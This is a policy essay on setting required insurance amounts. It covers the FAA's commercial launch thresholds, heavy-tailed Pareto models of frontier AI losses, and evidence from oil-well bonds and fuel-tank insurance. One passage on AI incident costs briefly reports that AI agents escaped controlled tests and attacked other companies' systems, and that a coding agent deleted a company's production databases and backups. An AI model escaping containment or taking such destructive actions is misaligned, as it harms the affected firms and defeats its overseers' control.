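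The committee's other arguments are weaker. It cited the clean record of American launches and said that third-party claims had been a small fraction of the required amounts. But 1,000 launches without an injury can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 1 in 330 per launch, so they can't show whether the risk is 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million.

It also argued that the threshold should match the FAA's safety limit for individuals, under which no member of the public may face more than a 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a casualty. The committee conceded that the two numbers measure different things. If 10,000 people along a coast each face a risk of 1 in 10 million, all of them are well within the limit, but the chance that the launch hurts somebody could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

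The FAA told the committee that, on present-day missions, a threshold of 1 in 1 million was unlikely to reduce the amounts to almost nothing, which answers the objection it raised in 1996. But this also suggests that today's launches are more likely to hurt somebody than the FAA assumed then, and a higher risk would not normally be a reason to require less insurance.

Of the 29 voting members, 26 accepted the committee's report as written and none voted against it. Most of them represented launch companies, spaceports and trade groups, which would benefit from lower amounts. The insurers and brokers on the committee also accepted it, even though they would have less insurance to sell. Nobody had the job of representing the taxpayers, who would take on the risk that insurance no longer covered.

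### The auditors' criticisms

GAO first criticised the calculation in 2012. It said that the FAA relied on a single accident when insurers routinely simulated tens of thousands, that the figure of $3 million per casualty was out of date, and that adding a flat 50% for property could overstate the total. The FAA then adopted the risk profile and cut the property factor to 25%, but kept the $3 million.

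That figure dates from 1988. Juries then often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident, and officials chose $3 million to be cautious. Consumer prices rose about 2.7 times between 1988 and 2024, so the same degree of caution would now require about $8 million. A research institute that the FAA hired to study the question recommended roughly doubling the $3 million figure.

By January 2021 the FAA, working with its industry advisers, had settled on $5 million per casualty, according to officials quoted by GAO. But the 2024 committee recommended keeping $3 million. It cited an average of $5.2 million for deaths in small-aircraft accidents, but argued that many casualties would be injuries, which cost less, and that the simulations were already cautious. It also feared that a higher figure would make insurance harder to buy.

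The committee is right that a casualty is not always a death. The FAA has also reasonably rejected the higher figure of $9.6 million that the Department of Transportation used in 2016 to value a life saved. That figure measures what people would pay to reduce a risk, but the insurance has to cover what a court would order a company to pay.

Using a low price per casualty to make up for a cautious model is harder to defend, because it changes what the threshold means. If each casualty in the example actually costs $5 million, $75 million would cover only 12 casualties once property damage is included. The warehouse accident would exceed that amount, and the chance of claims above it would be 3.5 in 10 million, while the limit in the regulations is 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, the FAA would have to require $125 million. With the correct price and a threshold of 1 in 1 million, it would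 require $62.5 million.

Congress told the FAA in 2015 to evaluate its method, so that the government would not bear more cost than intended and companies would not have to buy more insurance than necessary. GAO's 2018 report found that the FAA had not done this fully. The FAA gave these replies:

| GAO's criticism | FAA's reply |
|---|---|
| It changed its method without reconsidering the thresholds, which divide the risk between companies and the government. | That would require a change in regulations, and its staff were busy with other rules. |
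| It did not estimate the effect on insurance premiums or on the government's exposure. | Companies are reluctant to share what they pay. |
| It consulted companies and insurers too little. | It had already consulted industry advisers in 2013. |
| It had no guidance on which software to use, or when to estimate property damage separately. | Its existing process was adequate, though it was drafting guidance. |

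The reply about premiums is the most damaging, because the FAA cannot tell whether it is requiring too much insurance without knowing what insurance costs. The missing guidance could also matter, because adding 25% to the cost of casualties gives far too little if debris destroys an empty but expensive launch pad next door.

The Department of Transportation accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open. According to GAO's latest entries, from 2023, the FAA planned to address them when it revised the financial responsibility rules and was waiting for the industry committee's report.

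### Who pays above the insurance

The government has promised to seek money for third-party claims above the required amount, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. That was about $3.1 billion in 2017 and would be about $3.9 billion in 2024 dollars. Above that, the launch company is liable again, and the statute sets no limit on that liability.

Suppose the rocket with the $75 million requirement causes a $1 billion accident. The insurer would pay $75 million and the government the other $925 million. If the accident cost $5 billion, the government would pay about $3.9 billion and the company would owe the remaining $1 billion or so, if it had that much. Raising the requirement to $150 million would not help the victims of the $1 billion accident. It would mainly protect taxpayers, unless Congress refused to pay the government's share.

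Congress could refuse to pay excess third-party claims, because the government can pay only with money that Congress has provided. After an accident, the FAA would draw up a compensation plan and the president would submit it to Congress for approval, under the federal regulation *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* (eCFR). The government would not pay for harm caused by the wilful misconduct of the party seeking payment.

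For a few risks, the government promises to cover losses from the first dollar. These are risks that insurers normally exclude and that nobody covers at a reasonable price. Nuclear-powered spacecraft are the clearest case, since all space policies exclude nuclear material. The committee asked the FAA to say explicitly in its rules that the government would cover these launches. For such a launch, a company could have a large modelled loss and no private money to cover it.

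No claims have come close to the required amounts, so the arrangement is still untested. Its effect on safety is doubtful for the largest accidents. If Congress paid, the company in the example would owe nothing for any cost between $75 million and roughly $4 billion, although it would lose its rocket and probably its customers. Unlike reactor owners after a nuclear accident, other launch companies would not share the bill, so they have less reason to worry about a careless competitor.

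### What changed after 2025

Congress created the government's promise in 1988 and has extended it many times, as SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification* explains. The promise was due to expire on 30 September 2025, but a defence bill enacted in December 2024 extended it through September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

The promise therefore did not lapse. If Congress let it expire in 2028, the FAA could still calculate the same required amounts, but the company would be liable for all damages above them. If the company were a start-up, victims might then collect little more than the insurance.

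The FAA has not adopted the committee's advice on the threshold. It amended its financial responsibility rules in September 2024, mainly to apply changes Congress had made for astronauts and paying passengers. In July 2026 the eCFR's *Definitions* still set the threshold for third parties at 1 in 10 million. The FAA also proposed changes to launch licensing that month, but they mainly concerned environmental laws.

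The choice of threshold will matter more as launches become more common, because the threshold applies to each launch separately. Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026) reports that the United States carried out 217 commercial launches in 2025 and that the government expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. At 217 a year, with a 1 in 10 million chance each time, claims would exceed the required amount about once in 46,000 years. At 10,000 a year, they would exceed it about once in 1,000 years, or about once a century under the committee's threshold. These are the highest rates the thresholds allow if the model's probabilities and prices are right.

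## How an unknown, heavy-tailed loss affects the required amount

The FAA can ignore launch accidents with a probability below 1 in 10 million because its simulations estimate how quickly accidents become rarer as they get worse. Nobody has such an estimate for frontier AI. When losses are heavy-tailed, a modest error in that estimate can change the required amount a hundredfold.

### The Pareto formula

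The Pareto distribution is arguably the most popular model of heavy-tailed losses, according to Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. It gives the chance that a loss X exceeds an amount x:

P(X > x) = (θ ÷ x)^α

Here θ is the smallest loss that counts, and α is the tail index, which measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A lower α means a heavier tail.

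Suppose we count only AI incidents that cost at least $10 million. With a tail index of 1, one incident in ten costs more than $100 million and one in a hundred costs more than $1 billion, so a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. A loss ten times as large is about 32 times as rare with a tail index of 1.5, and only five times as rare with an index of 0.7.

One incident in 1,000 exceeds a loss of $10 million × 1,000^(1/α), which is the value of x at which the formula equals 1/1,000.

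| Tail index | Incidents costing over $500 million | Loss that one incident in 1,000 exceeds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3% | $1 billion | $30 million |
| 1 | 2% | $10 billion | No finite value |
| 0.7 | 6.5% | About $193 billion | No finite value |

The average is infinite at an index of 1 because every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to it. The part of each loss between $10 million and $100 million adds about $23 million to the average, the part between $100 million and $1 billion adds another $23 million, and so on indefinitely. At an index of 0.7, each range adds about twice as much as the one below it. At 1.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one below it, so the average is finite, at $30 million.

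Real losses are finite, since there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but say that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that putting a ceiling on them can give varying or misleading results. In the example with an index of 0.7, a ceiling of $1 trillion per incident makes the average loss about $1 billion, while a ceiling of $10 trillion makes it about $2.1 billion. The average therefore depends mostly on a guess about the worst possible catastrophe.

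Past incidents can't replace the guess. Insurers normally rely on the average of their past claims becoming steadier as claims accumulate, but if the tail index is 1 or below, that average never stabilizes. It drifts upwards and jumps whenever a record loss occurs.

### What a capped policy would pay

Now suppose a developer has a $500 million policy, which pays the whole of any smaller loss and $500 million of any larger one. If L is the policy limit, the average payment for one incident is:

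θ + θ × [(L ÷ θ)^(1−α) − 1] ÷ (1 − α)

When the tail index α is exactly 1, the formula becomes θ + θ × ln(L ÷ θ), so the average payment is $10 million + $10 million × ln 50, or about $49 million. The average payment is about $27 million when α is 1.5 and about $84 million when α is 0.7.

The highest of these payments is about three times the lowest, so an insurer that knew only that the tail index lay between 0.7 and 1.5 could still price the policy to within that factor. The payment is also $84 million whether the worst possible catastrophe costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The one-in-1,000 loss, however, varies by a factor of 193, so a legislator who wanted the required amount to cover the tail could defend $1 billion or $193 billion equally well.

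All of this is per incident, and the frequency of AI incidents is unknown too. Suppose a regulator wanted losses to exceed the required amount only once in 1,000 years on average. The amount would depend on how often incidents of at least $10 million happen:

| Frequency of incidents | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1 | Tail index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
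| One a year | $1 billion | $10 billion | $193 billion |
| Ten a year | $4.6 billion | $100 billion | $5.2 trillion |

A tenfold error about frequency multiplies the required amount by less than five at an index of 1.5, but by 27 at 0.7.

How often incidents occur also affects the price of the policy. If the policy covers every incident and the tail index is 1, its fair price ranges from about $5 million a year for one incident in ten years to about $490 million a year for ten incidents a year. But the insurer would soon be able to tell those two cases apart, and it can change its price every year.

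The tail index takes much longer to learn. With 100 incidents on record and a true index of 1, a standard estimate would typically fall between 0.8 and 1.2. Across that range, the estimated average payment on the $500 million policy would run from about $37 million to $69 million, and the estimated one-in-1,000 loss from about $3 billion to $56 billion.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts criteria for insurability that the insurance scholar Berliner published in 1982, including a bounded maximum loss and losses that are independent of each other. A policy limit bounds the insurer's loss on each policy, but it does not make the losses independent. If five developers each hold a $500 million policy from the same insurer and criminals find one way to defeat all their safeguards, the insurer could owe $2.5 billion at once.

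Insurers worry about this for AI users too. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

### What AI incidents have cost

The measured costs of AI are small so far. The insurer Allianz Commercial is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including claims over vehicle safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. It thinks these cases could easily cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). On current claims data, AI would not be among commercial insurers' 20 largest causes of loss.

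Fraud has cost more. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI logged $893 million in reported US losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025. The engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million to criminals who used deepfakes. However, AI developers may not be liable for much of this, since the criminals chose to commit the fraud and could have used many other tools.

Some larger figures come from lawsuits that the courts have not decided. A solar company is seeking at least $110 million from Google for alleged defamation in AI search summaries, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say that wrongful death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, and they mention multi-billion-dollar copyright cases over training data.

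These records mostly concern the wrong kinds of harm for setting a required amount. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates the recorded incidents and that lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. A developer that loses a copyright case might owe billions, but that award would not help estimate the cost of an AI-enabled attack on a power grid.

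A regulator who estimates the tail from past costs would count some alarming incidents as zero losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped controlled tests in 2026 and attacked other companies' systems, but the incidents caused no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*.

Insurers' records will also miss some losses caused by AI. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and recent backups. Many cyber policies are written for damage caused by intruders, so they may not cover damage by a company's own agent using valid credentials. In other cases, an insurer may pay the claim under an existing heading, such as crime or product liability, without recording that AI was involved.

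Counts of AI incidents are easier to find than their costs. The yearly total kept by the MIT AI Risk Initiative rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online. The total includes minor incidents, so it does not show how often an incident costs $10 million or more.

Trout and colleagues compared an index of incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

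A fall in the rate per use does not by itself justify a lower required amount, because the total number of incidents still rose. The same authors think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. They point out that in 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, while by 2026 AI models could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. If they are right, both the frequency and the tail index are changing, and even complete records of past incidents will be a poor guide to future losses.

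No frontier AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the cost of one has never been measured. Nobody appears to have published a tail index for AI losses, or a data-based estimate of how often large losses will happen. Proposals that need a number therefore assume one. For example, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds whose investors would lose their money after an AI catastrophe. It assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average and would want to be paid 10% to 14% a year. Part of the difference would compensate them for the uncertainty about the 2% figure.

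### Published loss scenarios

Without data, people describe a possible disaster and estimate its cost. Trout and colleagues write that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. A court would be unlikely to make one developer pay for most of that slowdown, so the $100 billion is more relevant to a required amount, although it is an illustration with no probability attached.

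*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that specialist AI insurers put the largest AI companies' potential legal liabilities in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. These insurers stand to gain from high estimates because they sell AI cover. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

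Scenarios for cyber catastrophes have a longer history, and their results vary widely. Trout's 2025 article collects several. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) cites another, in which Eling, Elvedi and Falco modelled six extreme events.

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| Attack on the US power grid, economic loss over five years (2015) | $1,024 billion |
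| Once-in-100-years loss to the world's financial sector (2018) | $270 billion to $350 billion |
| Selected scenarios, insured losses in the United States (2019) | $23.8 billion |
| Six extreme scenarios, economic loss (Eling, Elvedi and Falco) | $0.7 billion to $35 billion |
| Once-in-250-years insured loss in the United States (2023) | $30 billion |

Some of the estimates Trout collected count only insured losses, while others count years of lost economic growth. He thinks they may differ by no more than a factor of ten once they measure the same thing. That range would still be too wide for a statute, since the required amount could be $5 billion or $50 billion.

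Estimates of a loss can differ as much after the event as before it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Henderson and colleagues use an estimate of $1.7 billion for the economic loss, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. Anyone who fitted a Pareto curve to large technology failures would get a different tail depending on which estimate they used for this incident.

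### Cyber losses as the nearest data

Cyber losses are probably the closest thing to a record of AI losses. Both kinds of harm spread through software and can hit thousands of firms that depend on one supplier. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of large AI models.

The published tail indices are low. Chen and Wang list estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. With an index of 0.7, the $500 million policy in the example would fully cover a single incident about 94% of the time, and the remaining 6% of incidents would account for nearly all the harm.

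In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) could use only 3,792 of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, because the others lacked a recorded loss or basic facts about the company. In the 719 malicious data breaches, the median loss was $0.5 million and the average was $24.9 million, so a few very large cases dominated the total. Their tail index estimates generally implied an infinite average loss across industries and types of attack. They concluded that this could jeopardise the insurability of cyber risk.

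This is strong evidence that cyber losses are heavy-tailed, but weaker evidence for any particular tail index. Companies avoid reporting cyber incidents to protect their reputations, and the losses that do become public may be unusually large. Discarding 97% of the events could raise or lower the estimate.

Henderson and colleagues studied events that hit several companies at once, the kind that worries insurers most. They used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events, linked to over 5,000 claims. They ranked the events by number of victims because the claims did not give the full economic loss. The Pareto-type curve that fitted best had a tail index of 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims was about 5.5 times as rare.

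From this they estimated that a cyber event causing about $200 billion of losses would happen once every 206 years on average. They find this reassuring because natural disasters have caused losses of more than $200 billion twice in the past 20 years. But the standard deviation of their estimate was 621 years, three times the estimate. They also assumed that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims, and extended the curve to events 100 times larger than any in the data.

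A lognormal curve, which falls away faster for very large events and has a finite average, fitted slightly better than the power law, though not by enough to choose between them. If the lognormal curve is right, the $200 billion event could be far rarer than the power law implies. The two curves give similar probabilities for events of the sizes already seen, but different ones for the events that would determine a required amount.

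AI losses could have a lighter or a heavier tail than these. Henderson and colleagues argue that people react to a spreading attack in ways that limit it. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers. A developer could similarly shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but it could not recall a model that thieves had copied. AI could also contribute to a biological attack, where the losses would be mainly deaths. Chen and Wang note that deaths in pandemics also have a tail index below 1.

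### Insurers' record with new catastrophes

An insurer can set a price before there are any claims by building a causal model, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates each one, much as the FAA does for launches. Suppose criminals make ten serious attempts a year to use an AI model for a large cyberattack, 5% get past the safeguards, and 2% of those cause at least $10 million of damage. The expected frequency of such losses is 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year, or once a century.

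If each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true frequency could be anywhere from once in four years to once in 2,700 years. The insurer can narrow this range without waiting for a disaster, for instance by hiring experts to attack the safeguards and counting how often they succeed. Trout and colleagues recommend using such tests in place of missing claims data. They think models based on past claims will always lag behind AI capabilities, because the length of the tasks AI agents can do doubles roughly every four months.

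Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can model many AI risks accurately. They accept that insurers could learn to predict self-driving car crashes, which are public and frequent. But companies do not have to report many other AI incidents, and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI. The causes of these incidents also change, so a model that was accurate last year may not be accurate now.

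The best evidence for causal pricing comes from nuclear insurance. Trout describes a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were charging as if serious damage to a reactor core would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study from 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual events showed that the rate implied by the premiums was closer.

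This result is impressive, but premiums also pay for capital and profit, so the insurers may have expected accidents to be less frequent than their prices implied. They also only had to estimate how often a serious accident would happen, because the policy limit then capped their loss on one site at about $160 million.

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in commercial policies for no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks caused $32.5 billion of insured losses. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and the premium per dollar of cover at O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. Insurers have since bought models of terrorist attacks, and underwriters describe these models as very uncertain but better than nothing.

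During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers, which had long used epidemic models, came through fairly well. Business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and courts rejected some of the exclusions they had relied on. Cyber insurers had an unexpected rise in claims when people working from home became easier targets.

The cyber insurance record is the hardest to interpret. Trout points out that in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, claims came to only 32.4% of cyber premiums, although the attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses. He takes this as a sign that insurers had priced in such events. But the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, so much of the loss fell on insurers that had not priced cyber risk.

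Cyber insurers then faced a surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff say that the surge came in 2019 and 2020, that insurers had not anticipated it, and that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic and says insurers failed to foresee its side effects. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if claims were already rising in 2019, though Henderson and colleagues say the rise began in 2020.

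Trout concludes that insurers competently price "known unknowns", dangers they recognise but cannot measure well, such as a reactor meltdown. He finds that they fail badly with "unknown unknowns", dangers they have not thought of, such as the effect of lockdowns on cyber claims. He adds that governments and markets did no better at foreseeing these.

The distinction between known and unknown unknowns is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and had paid for attacks, but they did not foresee how large an attack could be. Frontier AI may present the same problem. Insurers already know that AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so these risks are known unknowns in name, but insurers do not know how large the losses could be.

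Trout also acknowledges that policy limits and exclusions protected the insurers in his successful cases. The record therefore suggests that insurers could price a capped layer of AI risk after some expensive mistakes, but it offers little evidence that they could price losses above the cap, which they have mostly declined to cover.

Trout suggests that a law could require AI insurers to search systematically for new dangers, perhaps together with the government, as American terrorism insurance law does. This would probably help insurers find dangers earlier, but it would not catch everything. An insurer that searched in 2019 would surely have listed a pandemic, but to protect its cyber business it would also have had to predict that governments would close offices, staff would work from home and criminals would take advantage.

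## Do larger required amounts make firms safer, or drive them out?

Even if insurers can price a capped layer of AI risk, legislators still have to decide how much cover to require. A larger required amount gives a firm more reason to be careful, as long as its premium falls when it takes care. But more cover also costs more, and past some point the firm will sell up or close, whether or not its activity is worth the risk. Economists have studied this trade-off mostly among small firms, such as Texas oil producers and petrol stations.

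### Where the trade-off comes from

Suppose two small chemical plants each earn $150,000 a year before accident costs. Each owner has $1 million in assets, and an accident at either plant would do $10 million of harm. The sound plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year. The faulty plant has a 2.5% chance, which its owner could cut to 1% by spending $40,000 a year on maintenance. The sound plant is worth running, since its expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the faulty plant is worth running only with the maintenance.

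Without a bond, the maintenance saves the owner of the faulty plant only $15,000 a year in expected losses, so the owner does not pay for it. If the state requires a bond that pays for harm above the owner's assets, the surety charges its expected payout plus 1.5% of the bond to cover paperwork, profit and the cost of collateral. If the surety can see the equipment's condition, it charges 2.5% of the bond for a well-kept plant and 4% for a neglected one.

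| Bond | Sound plant | Faulty plant |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1.7 million | Stays open | Stays open without maintenance |
| $1.7 million to $4 million | Stays open | Starts maintenance |
| $4 million to $5.6 million | Stays open | Closes |
| Above $5.6 million | Closes | Closes |

The best amount in this example is between $1.7 million and $4 million, well below the $10 million of harm, because of the surety's extra 1.5% charge. If the surety charged only its expected payout, a $9 million bond would cover all the harm above the owner's assets, both plants would stay open, and the faulty one would start maintenance.

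The result is worse if the surety cannot see the equipment and charges everyone 4%. The owner of the faulty plant never pays for maintenance. That plant closes once the bond passes about $3.1 million, and the sound plant closes at $3.5 million.

The economist Judson Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, puts these costs into a formal model. Let y be the firm's assets, β the bond, v the harm and u the surety's costs. Leaving collateral aside, the price of the bond is:

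E[min(max(v − y, 0), β)] + u

The surety pays the harm that exceeds the firm's assets, y, up to β. Another dollar of bond raises the expected payout by a dollar times the probability that harm exceeds y + β. For the sound plant, this is one cent a year. If the extra dollar would be needed only once in 10,000 years, the expected payout on it is a hundredth of a cent a year, and a charge of 1.5 cents for paperwork and capital would be 150 times that. The case for a larger amount therefore weakens as the extra coverage becomes less likely to be needed, unless the insurer's charge falls too.

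Some closures are desirable. In Boomhower's model, firms that can escape accident costs through bankruptcy produce too much. Small firms also gain an advantage because they have less to lose, so they can survive even where large firms would produce more cheaply. A bond removes part of that advantage. But Boomhower also warns that underwriting and collateral costs can shut out responsible firms that are barely profitable. Whether a requirement is too high therefore depends on which firms leave and what happens to their business, not only on how many close.

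### Texas oil and gas producers

Boomhower could observe this in Texas, which had required bonds from some oil and gas producers since 1991 and passed a law in June 2001 extending the requirement to all of them. The bonds cover costs such as plugging an "orphan well", which a bankrupt producer never sealed with cement and which may leak into groundwater.

Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, so firms could not choose it. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them.

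The requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from the roughly 10 percent that would have left anyway. Using Louisiana producers as a comparison group puts the increase at 7.5 points. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, shows the share of firms that left, by size, for years starting in March.

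| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds begin) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest fifth of firms had revenue below about $27,000 a year in 2010 dollars, while the largest fifth had more than about $1 million. In 2003, exit rates fell below their earlier level, so some of the firms that quit in 2002 may already have been close to leaving.

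Much of the exiting firms' business survived. The smallest three-fifths of firms transferred 12.8% of their most productive leases to new operators in 2002, compared with 3.9% in a normal year. Small firms that stayed in business cut output by about 5%. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) reports that most production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

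Pollution also fell. Firms leaving the industry went from abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month to about three, and violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The fall was among small producers, and large ones showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

Boomhower also found that well blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs. Blowouts are the closest thing in the data to a serious accident, but this is the weakest of the environmental results. Comparing Texas with Louisiana reduces the estimate to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he cannot show that the firms affected by the law had fewer blowouts. He also measures the improvement in blowouts and violations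 from June 2001, nine months before any firm needed a bond under the new law. Firms may have cleaned up early to get a better price on their bonds, but something else could have started the decline.

The evidence on orphan wells is stronger, because the drop came when the firms leaving the industry had bonds. Part of the drop may still have occurred because the weakest firms had left the year before.

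### Bonds that are too small

The Texas study compares having a bond with having none, so it cannot show whether doubling the bond would have a greater effect. Boomhower thinks other oil-producing states would benefit from raising their requirements at least to the Texas level. Many of those requirements were low. *Managing Environmental Liability* (Ho, Shih and colleagues, 2018) compared bonds with the actual cost of plugging orphan wells in 13 states and found that the bonds did not cover the average cost in 11.

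A low requirement also lets a large company pass its old wells to a firm with few assets. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises later research that compared how often owners plug idle wells five years after a sale and found that cleanup is less likely after a transfer. Plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, according to the University of Michigan's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, and the required sums are often too low to make owners do it. Resources' *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* proposes requiring an adequate bond from the start of a well's life, while it still earns money.

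### Fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana

In the late 1980s Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund for petrol tank leaks. The funds met the federal requirement for at least $1 million of cover per leak and typically charged owners about $100 a year for each tank.

By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares how many sites per 100 had a reported leak each year in the two states.

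| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Over eight years, this amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks and roughly $400 million less in cleanup costs.

The estimate depends on how one compares the states. Michigan began with a higher leak rate and more old tanks, so its rate had more room to fall when a 1998 federal deadline forced owners everywhere to upgrade or close old tanks. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The actual rate was 0.94 lower, or about 2,000 fewer leaks instead of 3,200. Private insurance still seems to have helped, but perhaps by less than the original estimate.

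The effect is plausible because insurers charged less for safer tanks. In 1997 three insurers quoted $825 to $1,350 a year for a new three-tank fibreglass system. For an unprotected steel system from 1975, one refused cover and the other two quoted $3,800 and $5,610. At a major insurer's 2004 prices, an owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks would have saved about $3,300 in premiums in the first year, more than the roughly $2,700 that Yin and colleagues estimated it cost to replace them a year early. An owner covered by a state fund would have saved nothing on premiums.

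Private insurance did not drive out more businesses in Michigan than closed in Illinois. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. Private insurance cost an extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year, which was small compared with the $100,000 to $200,000 it cost to open a petrol station. But the sites that closed in Michigan had leaked at almost twice the rate of those that closed in Illinois. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from such closures and half from sites that stayed open.

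Both systems required at least $1 million of cover, so this study tests the effect of who carries the risk, not of how large the required amount is. The amount may still have mattered. It was about eight times the average cleanup cost of $125,000, so an insurer could lose the whole cost of an ordinary leak and had good reason to care about every tank.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work with small firms where fines do not. According to Boomhower, their data cover seven states where leaks fell after owners had to buy private insurance, but he considers statewide totals too coarse to show how individual firms responded.

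### When insurers refuse to sell

Petrol stations had argued in the 1980s that the requirement would close many of them, because private cover was scarce and expensive. The fear was reasonable at the time, but by 1995 enough insurers were selling tank cover for Michigan to rely on them. A lack of cover when a law passes is therefore weak evidence that insurers will never sell it.

In 1994 the mutual associations that insure most of the world's large ships refused to act as guarantors under the Oil Pollution Act. They objected that claimants could sue a guarantor directly and that it would lose most of the defences in its ordinary policies. Without guarantors, tankers might have had to stay away from American ports when the new rules began to apply to them at the end of December. But new companies formed to sell the guarantees, and tankers continued to use American ports.

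The mutuals objected mainly to the terms of the guarantee. They kept selling their usual spill insurance, so the new guarantors mostly had to pay only if that insurance failed. The episode suggests that lawmakers should not give way when insurers first refuse, but not that new sellers will appear for a risk that nobody already insures.

### Do insurers reduce risk at all?

Insurance can make a firm less careful unless the insurer counters this, for example by inspecting the firm, charging it more or refusing to cover it. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He notes that sceptics can point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or taught policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

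Schwarcz and Wolff use cyber insurance to make the sceptical case. Cyber insurers usually judge a customer's security with a long questionnaire that often misses details such as how the company has set up its encryption. They base most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security may not get a lower premium. An insurer that asked for a proper inspection could lose the customer to a less demanding rival.

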